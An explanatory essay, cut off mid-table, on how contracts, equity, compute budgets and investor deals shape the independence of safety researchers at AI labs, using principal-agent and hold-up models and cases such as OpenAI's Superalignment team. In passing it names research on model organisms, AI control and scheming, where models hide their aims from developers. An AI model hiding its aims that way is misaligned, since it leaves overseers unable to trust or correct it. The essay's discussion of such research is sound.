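# Contract terms that protect independent safety research inside funded AI labs

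## What independence means for a safety researcher a lab pays

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse, accident or behaviour their makers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people in the field call them labs. A lab holds the training data, the records of how people use its products, the unreleased versions of its models and the computing power for large experiments. Outsiders can study what a lab sells or releases, but they need its permission for the rest. So a large share of safety researchers either earn a salary from a lab or rely on one for access.

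Medicine and accounting have long had similar arrangements. Drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, and firms pay the accountants who audit them. In both fields, independence depends heavily on the terms of the contract. The same is true at AI labs, where the contract covers everything from initial funding to what a researcher may say after leaving.

### The chain from funder to researcher

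Investors put money into a lab and expect a return. Donors also fund safety work, though most of their money now goes to universities and nonprofits. The lab's executives divide money and computing power among teams, including the safety team, and the head of that team hires the researcher. In each of these relationships, one party, which economists call the principal, wants work done, and another, the agent, does it. The agent has its own interests and knows more about the work. Because the principal cannot easily check the work, it steers the agent through budgets, pay and approvals. The public may have the most to lose from a bad result, but it is not a party to any of these contracts.

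Safety researchers who have never worked at a lab can also depend on one for money or access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, Google DeepMind distributes $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety researchers, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI both give out credits for using their models, typically worth about $1,000 or less. Outside evaluators, the organisations that test a lab's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, may take no money from the lab but still depend on it for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes them as working within a lopsided power dynamic and without uniform rules.

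### Four powers

Independence means that a researcher can choose the question, get the evidence, reach the conclusion and disclose it, without being penalized for unwelcome results. A lab can control the research by controlling any one of these steps. For example, it could let a researcher study whether its chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it, but block her from disclosing what she finds.

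- **Choosing the question.** The lab offers her data, computing time, a free hand with her conclusions and a promise to publish, for any project on a list that its product managers drew up. Dependence is not on the list.
- **Getting the evidence.** She may study dependence and publish whatever she finds, but the legal department will not release the conversation logs. She surveys forty volunteers instead and has little to report.
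- **Reaching the conclusion.** She gets the logs, and the lab publishes her data in full. A review committee writes the verdict, however, and finds the effect to be within acceptable limits, which it set after seeing her figures.
- **Disclosing it.** She picks the question, reads the logs and writes her own conclusion. The report then goes into an internal folder, because her confidentiality agreement covers it.

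A lab can get these results without forbidding anything. If it denies her a promotion because of the study on dependence, she was free to do the study only by accepting a penalty, and the next researcher will have noticed. The four losses also differ in how easy they are to detect. A suppressed report is easier to detect than a study nobody proposed, because at least the report's author knows about it, while the unproposed study leaves no record.

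### The documents that hold the terms

These powers are spread across several documents. An employee usually begins with an offer letter, which states the job, the salary and the size of the equity grant, but often includes little about research. With it comes a confidentiality and invention agreement, in which the employee promises to keep the company's information secret and to hand over ownership of what they create. Standard forms define the secret information so broadly that it includes research results and even ideas. The equity plan sets the rules for everyone who holds the company's shares or options, including what happens to those holdings when someone leaves. When an employee leaves, the lab may present a separation agreement, which typically offers money or other benefits in exchange for new promises, such as silence or a waiver of legal claims.

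Researchers outside the lab sign different agreements from employees. A grant agreement ties money to a project and may set conditions on reporting and publication. An evaluation agreement gives a testing organisation access to models or staff and sets out what it may publish. A manager's oral promise of freedom to publish, made during recruitment, offers little protection if the written documents contradict it, and many contracts contain a clause that cancels earlier promises.

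A researcher's equity can be worth more than her salary. It vests, or becomes hers, in instalments, commonly over four years, and usually none of it vests before a first date called the cliff. Suppose a lab promises 4,800 shares over 48 months with a cliff at month 12. A researcher who leaves after 11 months owns none of them. At month 12 she owns 1,200 shares, and each further month adds 100. While the lab remains private, its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so to sell them she must wait for a listing or for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may turn their equity into cash. The lab generally has a large say in when that happens and who may sell. She therefore has a conflict of interest, even if nobody mentions it, because her wealth rises and falls with the lab's prospects.

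### Which safety work labs have reasons to do

If commercial interest steers the choice of questions, the effect should show in what labs publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for this effect in 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers took papers from the companies' websites and from a preprint server, including preprints only if the first author listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. (The figures come from the corrected version of September 2024, because a fault in the code had dropped some papers from the original.) They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, and separately asked what a company would gain from each kind of work in reputation, in dealing with regulation and in the usefulness of its products.

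| Area of research | Papers | Commercial reasons, as Delaney and colleagues judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's preferences) | 31 | Strong: chatbots become more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirect: helps with hiring, and better understanding may lead to better models |
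| Robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Strong: opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: regulators ask for them, and companies can shape the tests |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak: remedies could make AI agents less valuable |
| Honest AI | 3 | Strong in principle: reliable answers sell, though some methods are far from use |
| Safety by design (alternatives to present training methods) | 2 | Weak: long-term and speculative |
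| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate: helps with privacy law and avoids embarrassing leaks |
| Model organisms (small models deliberately built to misbehave) | 1 | Weak or negative: may invite regulation and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed: useful, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control (keeping a model harmless even if it has bad aims) | 0 | Weak: little publicity value and no known regulation |

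The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. The entry on model organisms shows how a company's incentives can discourage research on a subject. If a company demonstrates in its own experiments how a model might deceive people, it produces evidence for regulators, and a court may more readily find it negligent if something later goes wrong. Delaney and colleagues named model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as the areas likely to progress slowly without outside money.

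The table somewhat supports the idea that money determines which questions labs study. Business incentives match the paper counts fairly well at the top of the table but poorly in the middle, where honest AI has a good business case and three papers, while interpretability has an indirect business case and 19 papers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that the company's values and history might explain this better than corporate incentives in general. They also rated the incentives themselves, so the right-hand column is informed opinion, not an independent test of the counts. They could not see unpublished work, which matters most for robustness, because publishing a defence may help attackers.

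The Future of Life Institute's index has since extended an existing list of company papers relevant to extreme risks up to 31 May 2026. The list has 46 papers from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and four from Alibaba Cloud, with none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic's annual number rose from seven in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to nine. These counts aren't broken down by subject, so they don't show whether the neglected areas caught up. But the same index lists model organisms and control among the subjects of Anthropic's paid four-month fellowship for outside researchers. For Anthropic at least, the prediction about model organisms looks too pessimistic, and Delaney and colleagues had flagged that company as a possible exception.

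Measuring safety research as a share of a lab's output can give a different impression from counting papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title, and found that the safety share of Anthropic's output was declining. The count left out a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work, which may explain part of the decline.

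The widest survey, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), also covers universities. It drew 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies and six American universities. A keyword search of all the papers' titles and abstracts found that only 4% of the company papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial use, or legal liability. After adjusting for shared authorship, six company papers concerned behavioural effects such as persuasion and flattery, and none addressed addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial motives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But the figure for universities, which do not sell chatbots, was only 6%. A difference of two percentage points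 is weak evidence that commercial motives are responsible, though a lack of data could be holding the universities back, since the companies keep the usage logs and incident reports that such studies need.

### Inside or outside

People disagree about where a safety researcher should work. One camp holds that nobody with equity in a lab can be independent of it. A finding that a model is dangerous may delay a launch or bring on regulation, and either can lower the value of the researcher's shares. She knows this while deciding which results to double-check and how strongly to word them. Good faith does not remove the problem, because neither she nor her readers can measure her bias. A lab can also use honest research for its own ends by deciding how to present it to the press and to legislators.

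Ordinary office life adds to the pressure. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, after three years as a researcher there, to found what became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. She explained in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and effective arguing for safety from outside.

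The opposing camp replies that an independent researcher without evidence or influence is of little use. Strauss and colleagues, who want more outside research, provide much of the support for this argument. Only labs hold the user logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results, and academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company to approve publication. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve deeper access for selected testing partners. Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral publish their models' weights, so outsiders can study the models themselves, but the weights do not show how a company trains or monitors its next system.

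Influence is harder to document. In the same survey, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for university papers. Citations measure attention among researchers, and some of that attention is surely due to the famous products behind the papers. The better argument is timing, because a researcher inside the lab can find a fault during training and go directly to the people who can fix it, whereas an outsider often first sees the model a few weeks before release or after it.

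The two camps are largely talking about different powers. Equity affects what a researcher concludes and discloses, while access affects what evidence they can examine. The claim that equity rules out independence altogether seems too strong if independence comes in degrees, since a researcher with vested shares and a written right to publish is in a better position than a colleague whose first shares vest in a month. The insiders' argument shows that somebody must have access, but it doesn't show that this person must be on the payroll.

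A middle position is to give an outside researcher an employee's access without making them an ordinary employee. In 2024 a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, became a contractor at Anthropic to run experiments on the company's models for a project on scheming, in which models hide their aims from their developers. He received no equity and asked for as little pay as possible. Supporters say this arrangement removes the largest financial conflict, leaves the researcher's own organisation in charge of how to present the work, and could reduce duplication if the same outsiders worked with several labs. The idea has since spread to evaluators. By November 2026 METR had employee-level access at Anthropic (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*), and OpenAI had signed up four organisations (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI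 safety agreement with four firms*). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers OpenAI's terms short of employee-level access.

Critics answer that dependence on access is itself a conflict of interest, since a contractor may hope for another term or, without a fixed term, fear that the arrangement will end. Delaney and colleagues raised a related worry that paid evaluators might design easy tests if labs prefer to work with those who do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

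Defenders of the middle position mostly accept this but dispute the size of the effect. They say losing access would hurt a research project but would not cost the researcher a salary and shares. That seems right for someone whose employer has other funders and projects, but doubtful for an organisation that only tests frontier models. Nobody appears to have measured either effect, so the disagreement rests on intuition for now. The critics' point also applies to people who are not under contract, because a researcher who hopes a lab will admit her one day has the same reason to stay quiet. Contract terms cannot protect her before she has signed a contract, so she would need a public rule on how the lab chooses whom to admit.

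## Working out who can put pressure on the research

Prohibitions are easy to find in a draft contract, but penalties for an unwelcome result are harder to find because they often come from ordinary clauses in different documents, such as a bonus in one and a right to end access in another. Two economic models help to find them. One explains how pay affects the way people divide their effort between tasks, and the other explains how people lose bargaining power once they have put work into something that another party controls.

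### How a bonus draws effort from scrutiny

In the simplest case there is one task. A lab wants a researcher to work on it but cannot see how hard she tries, so it pays her partly by results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, build their model from these parts:

- **Effort**, t, is the time and attention she gives the task. It costs her C(t), and each further hour costs more than the last.
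- **The measure**, x = t + ε, is what the lab sees. The noise, ε, averages zero and has variance σ². If the lab counts published papers, the noise includes luck with reviewers.
- **Risk aversion**, r, is the strength of her dislike of uncertain income.
- **The linear wage**, w = β + αx, adds a bonus to a fixed salary, β. The bonus rate, α, is her extra pay for each unit of the measure.

She keeps working until another hour costs her as much as the bonus adds to her pay. A higher rate therefore buys more effort, but it also ties more of her income to luck, and the lab has to compensate her for that with a higher fixed salary. The rate that leaves the two of them with the most to share is

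α = B′ / (1 + r·C″·σ²)

where B′ is the value to the lab of a little more effort, and C″ is how quickly the cost of an extra hour rises. With the invented values B′ = 1, C″ = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If the measure gets worse and the variance rises to 1.5, the best rate falls to 0.25.

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some of those tasks produce nothing that can be counted. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on what the tests covered and neglect students' curiosity and writing. Similarly, a safety researcher might have a target for the number of evaluations she finishes before a launch. She should also look for reasons why a reassuring result could be wrong, but a lab can hardly count that work.

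With several tasks, the formula becomes

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

Here α is a list of bonus rates and B′ a list of values, with one entry per task. Σ is a table of the noise in the measures, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The table [Cᵢⱼ] records how an extra hour on one task changes the cost of the next hour on each task. When two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive. If the lab can measure task 1 but has no measure at all of task 2, the best bonus on task 1 is

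α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The top line is the value of each extra hour that the bonus draws into measured work, minus the value of the scrutiny that hour displaces. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of scrutiny she gives up for each of those hours.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she works on a flat salary and, because she likes the job, spends 20 hours a week on evaluations and 20 on scrutiny. Each extra hour on evaluations displaces half an hour of scrutiny. A strong bonus then raises her evaluation time to 30 hours, which cuts her scrutiny to 15. She works five more hours a week in total, and her manager sees only the increase in evaluations.

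The best bonus rate depends on how much the lab values the scrutiny it loses. In this example, r and the noise keep their initial values, B₁, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, and C₁₂ is 0.5. If an hour of scrutiny is worth as much to the lab as an hour of evaluations, the best rate drops from 0.5 to 0.29. If scrutiny is worth twice as much, the best rate is zero, even with a perfect measure of the evaluations.

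However, B₂ is the value of scrutiny to the lab, and the formula leaves out the public's interest in it. If a lab puts no value on scrutiny, for example because a worrying finding could delay a launch, its best rate would be 0.57, which is higher than if the two tasks did not compete at all. So the model supports flat pay for safety researchers only if the lab wants the scrutiny, and a large bonus on countable output is some evidence that it doesn't.

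Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them. Any bonus on the measured task then leads her to spend all her time on it, so if the other task is essential, a fixed wage is best even if she does not mind risk. This result assumes that people will willingly work up to some point without a bonus, which seems true of most researchers. The evidence they cite comes from other trades. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically had no explicit bonus. This fits the theory, since the salaried managers had to look after a business whose long-term value was hard to measure, but it does not test how researchers behave.

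Researchers on a flat salary can still be rewarded for work that can be counted. *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016), a summary of contract theory for the Nobel prize in economics, describes work by Holmström on employees who work hard because of what they may earn later. A researcher without a bonus may still want a promotion, and if the promotion committee counts papers, she will care how many she publishes. Equity similarly gives her a reason to care about the lab's market value.

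The same theory explains some restrictions that may look unrelated to pay. A lab can get more effort on a task by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should restrict outside activities most when performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can therefore have more freedom than an official on a fixed wage. So a lab that sensibly pays its safety researchers a flat salary also has a reason to limit their outside teaching, advising and writing, even if it has no wish to silence them. But these activities help researchers build a reputation that does not depend on the lab.

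Another of their results suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab could set targets for the people who run evaluations and pay a flat salary to those who question the results. This would help where the tasks can be cleanly separated, but in research they often can't be, because the person who ran an experiment tends to know best how it could mislead.

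### Why bargaining power shifts after work begins

The second model begins with an example from Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, in which a publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. This just covers $1,500 of running costs and $4,000 for the machine. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the price down towards $3,500, the most any other customer would pay. The owner does better to accept than to refuse, although he would never have bought the machine on those terms. The publisher can take up to $2,000 a day from him in this way only because he has already invested. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, calls this danger hold-up.

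A clear contract reduces the problem but does not end it. Klein and colleagues point out that a press owner could threaten to remove the press from a newspaper even if doing so were illegal, because the newspaper would lose a lot while it waited for a court to rule. An evaluator who loses access to a model six weeks before launch is in much the same position, because she may not win the dispute until after the launch, when the result matters less.

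Many disputes concern events that the contract never mentioned. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties wrote down, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner of the asset. If a printing contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to have one. Similarly, if an evaluation agreement grants access to a model but does not mention the model's next version, the lab decides whether the evaluator sees it.

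Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipower owns the yacht, the chef must later reach agreement with both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split gives him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and needs only the customer's agreement. He then expects 120, so he learns it. The change of owner affects his decision only by reducing the number of people who can block him.

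Moore (1991) argues in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* that people influence one another through control of physical assets, because nobody can buy or sell a person's human capital. A lab cannot own a researcher's judgement, but it can influence her by owning the computers, models and records she needs to use it.

An evaluator's independent status may therefore matter less than it appears to. Hart and Moore see an advantage in working for a separate firm, because a customer can drop only the whole firm, while an employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest. But that advantage depends on the firm having its own assets. Grossman and Hart draw no distinction between employees and contractors when one company provides all the tools. If a lab supplies every model and machine, and can cancel one evaluator's pass while her colleagues stay, it has much of an employer's power over her.

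### Why a lab may refuse a clause that creates value

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a research project is worth 20√i to the researcher and the lab together, where i is the researcher's investment, measured in the same units. The next unit of investment adds 10/√i, so investing more is worthwhile until i reaches 100. At that point the project is worth 200, or 100 after subtracting the investment.

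Suppose instead that the two sides can't fix their shares beforehand. The work has no value without the lab's models, so once it exists they bargain and split its value equally. The researcher bears the whole cost but expects only half the value, so she invests 25. If an exit clause lets her take 60% of the value with her when she leaves, they bargain over only the remaining 40%. She then expects 80% in total (her 60% plus half of the rest), so she invests 64.

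| Arrangement | Investment | Value of the project | Value after investment | Researcher's gain | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100 | 200 | 100 | Depends on the split | Depends on the split |
| Equal split afterwards | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Researcher can take 60%, equal split of the rest | 64 | 160 | 96 | 64 | 32 |

The exit clause raises the net value from 75 to 96 but reduces the lab's share from 50 to 32. A lab that looks only at its share will refuse the clause, and its negotiators may sincerely believe it is a bad deal.

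The researcher gains 39 from the clause and the lab loses 18, so she can compensate the lab and still come out ahead. If she pays the lab 28 at the start, perhaps by accepting a lower salary for a while, the lab ends up with 60 and she ends up with 36, both more than under the equal split. The payment does not weaken her incentive to invest, because she owes it however much work she later does.

For this to work, she must be able to afford the price, the two sides must roughly agree on the numbers, and the lab must be unable to take the clause back later. Klein and colleagues doubted a similar arrangement, in which an employee pays a lump sum up front for higher wages later, because the employer can cut the wages once it has the money. An exit right that still needs a manager's approval on the last day has the same weakness. If researchers have to buy independence out of their salaries, those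 with savings will get more of it. A donor could pay instead, and may have good reason to, because the 20√i does not include the public benefit of the research.

### From money to findings

These theories concern prices and profits, but the same reasoning applies to what a researcher writes. In the earlier example of the study on chatbot dependence, the researcher has spent eight months building her whole analysis around the lab's conversation logs. Suppose the finished study is worth 100 to her with the logs and 40 with only her survey of volunteers. A manager asks her to describe the effect as limited, and she thinks this wording would reduce the study's value to her by 45.

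Suppose a researcher has 40 if she refuses and loses the logs, and 55 if she agrees (all numbers here are invented). She may well agree, even though the lab has censored nothing. With a firm right to the logs until publication, she could refuse and keep the full 100. A partial backup could also be enough. For example, if a university held a sample of the logs that left her with 60 after refusing, she would do better to refuse than to agree.

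A lab can put pressure on a researcher by controlling her access to models and staff, as it can with data. It can retire the version of the chatbot she tested, so that she cannot repeat a disputed experiment, or move the engineer who understands the logging system to another team. A manager may never have to make a threat, because the researcher can work out for herself, while drafting, what she might lose.

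A researcher who expects this may avoid putting herself in that position. Klein and colleagues predict that people who fear hold-up will make fewer investments that tie them to one partner. In safety research, that could mean using openly released models or choosing questions that need little from the lab. Such projects are safer for the researcher, but the pressure that seemed to threaten only her conclusion has then also changed her choice of question.

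### What the models leave out

Reputation is a large omission in Grossman and Hart's model, which treats the relationship as a single event, though they acknowledge that repeated dealings may change the incentives. Klein and colleagues give reputation an important role, because a firm that cheats one partner may lose the others. Similarly, a lab that mistreats a well-known researcher could find it harder to recruit the next one. But this protects researchers only if others hear about the mistreatment and the lab expects to need them. A confidentiality agreement can keep them from hearing about it, and a sufficiently valuable launch can matter more to the lab than future recruiting.

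Many people at labs also want their models to be safe, and if both sides had exactly the same aim, no bonus would be needed in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A shared mission probably prevents much of the conflict that the formulas suggest, but it does not always favour independence. A researcher who believes the world is safer if her lab leads may agree to soften a finding for the sake of the mission, even if nobody threatens her access.

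The numerical example left out the lab's own investment, which is central to Grossman and Hart's theory. Suppose the lab invests j in tools and data, which adds another 20√j to the project's value. With an equal split of everything, each side invests 25, and the total value net of investment is 150. If the researcher could leave with 60% of the whole project, she would invest 64, but the lab would expect only a fifth of the return on its own contribution and would invest 4, so the total would fall to 132. Under a narrower clause that let her take 60% of what her own work added and none of what the lab added, the total would rise to 171. The lab therefore has a fair objection to broad exit rights, but a much weaker one to letting her keep the methods and results from her own work.

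A researcher can also hold up a lab. Klein and colleagues describe pickers who refuse to start harvesting $400,000 worth of ripe peaches unless they receive almost all of that amount. The only person who can run a required safety test could make a similar demand the week before a launch. Some notice periods and handover duties protect the lab against this.

Finally, these models don't distinguish good reasons for secrecy from bad ones. Logs contain private conversations, and a detailed paper on an AI model's weaknesses could help an attacker. A lab must be able to cut off access quickly after a security breach, so a contract that forbade withdrawing access would be reckless. A contract can limit the reasons for withdrawing it, but someone then has to judge whether the reason given is the real one.

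In *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, Holmstrom (1999) makes the broader criticism that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. He notes that in practice firms own nearly all the assets they use and employees rarely own any. The same is true of labs, so a researcher is unlikely to negotiate ownership of a frontier model, but she can realistically ask for a limit on the lab's right to exclude her from it.

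### Mapping the pressure

The researcher can find where she needs such limits by listing everything the project requires and asking who can withdraw each item, how fast, for what reason, and how losing it would harm her. Here is an invented example for the dependence study after eight months.

| Resource | Who can withdraw it | How fast | For what reason | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
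| Conversation logs | Legal department | Same day | Any | Most of eight months' work |
| The tested version of the chatbot | Head of product | At the next release | Routine replacement | She cannot repeat disputed tests |
| Computing time | Executive in charge of budgets | Each quarter | Needs of other teams | Two months' delay |
| An engineer's help | The engineer's manager | One week | Reassignment | Slower work until she learns the system |
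| Salary | Head of the safety team | 30 days | Any lawful reason | Income and unvested shares |

"Who" should name a person or committee, along with anyone who can give them orders. The five rows in this map name five different people or departments, but if they all report to the executive who wants to launch the chatbot, that executive can put pressure on the researcher in all five ways. The same check should extend up to the funder, because an investor with no say over the logs may still be able to replace the executive.

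When she assesses how quickly someone can stop the research, she should count delay and non-renewal as well as cancellation. A four-month wait for approval can stop a six-month project even if nobody refuses it. When she assesses the reasons they can use, she should look at what the contract omits, because the lab generally decides whatever it leaves open. A clause that allows only "security" reasons is better than one that allows "any reason", but the difference may be small if the lab alone decides what counts as a security problem.

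A researcher can estimate how much she would lose if the lab withdrew its support by listing what she would have left the next day. She should do this for both the first and last months of the study, since the same clause may let the lab undo a week's work early on and the whole study later. She should also ask how withdrawing would harm the lab. If regulators expect the study before launch, the lab's threat to stop it is less believable.

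She should first try to change the rows where a withdrawal could happen quickly, for almost any reason, and do serious harm to her work. Each column suggests a type of clause she can ask for: a decision-maker outside the product team, a notice period, a closed list of reasons, or a backup that reduces the harm. But securing a single row may achieve little. Even if she wins a permanent right to the logs, she won't be able to defend her results if the head of product retires the chatbot version. When the study is three months from completion, 90 days' notice on all five rows would protect her better than a permanent right to one, because she could finish before any withdrawal took effect.

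## Securing money and computing power before the work starts

A researcher has the most bargaining power before she starts, when the lab has no finished work of hers to delay. The main things to settle then are money and computing power (compute). Both pass from the funder to the lab to the team, and the lab's executives can change the safety team's share at the next budget meeting.

Pressure can pass down this chain without anyone mentioning safety research or the investor knowing that it is affected. Suppose an investor will release its next instalment only if the lab's revenue reaches a target by December. To meet it, the executives move a launch up to October and give the product team most of the chips in September, when the safety team had planned to test the new model.

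### What funders have obtained from labs

A board seat is the most direct right available to a funder. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, obtained one at OpenAI with a grant of $30 million over three years, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grantmaker's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to achieve more than the money, but its published account mentions no minimum safety budget.

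The same account disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the account before publication. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the real benefit to OpenAI was the endorsement of a respected safety funder. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Outsiders can't tell what the other directors would have done without him, so it is hard to say whether the seat was worth the price.

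Amazon and Google have put far more money into Anthropic, but their stock has no voting rights. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, which made the two stakes worth over $300 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon owns 14.7% of the company and Google owns 13.7% (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust elects the majority of the directors.

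But these investors have other kinds of influence. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's customers, distributors and competitors. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* reported that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their cloud services, and that Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business within ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Regardless of who holds the votes, Anthropic's executives need revenue to keep growing, which gives them a reason to favour launches.

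Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Before 2025 it had invested about $13 billion in return for a capped share of profits and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. When the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. Most of the staff threatened to go, and Altman was back at OpenAI within days.

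In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received about 27% of the corporation. Under the terms the two companies announced, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. Independent experts must confirm any claim to have reached AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, which left OpenAI freer to choose its suppliers.

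Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for more autonomy through a separate legal structure, partly because they thought that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that May. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and the combined lab is still part of Google. The founders could have refused to sell in 2014 without such a structure, but they could no longer insist on one once Google owned the lab and paid its bills.

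Voting rights are therefore a poor guide to a funder's influence. None of these deals, as the parties have publicly described them, guarantees a safety team any particular amount of money or compute, so terms that protect a lab from its investors may not protect its safety team from the lab itself.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI once promised a specific share of its compute to safety research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), the company announced a team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

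*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders set each team's compute budget and reviewed it every quarter. Between reviews, teams could request extra "flex" compute, but the leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one person said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

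Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, lost his board seat and stopped working at the company. He had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a dispute over who should run the company worsened a safety team's compute shortage, perhaps without anyone involved wanting that.

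Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members within the company. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, and his sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. The public therefore has these sources' accounts but no record of who made which requests.

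### What the wording allowed

Even with such a record, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

The numbers in the table below are invented. OpenAI starts with secured capacity for 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity then triples every year. Each percentage is the team's share of capacity in that year.

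| Year | Capacity | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
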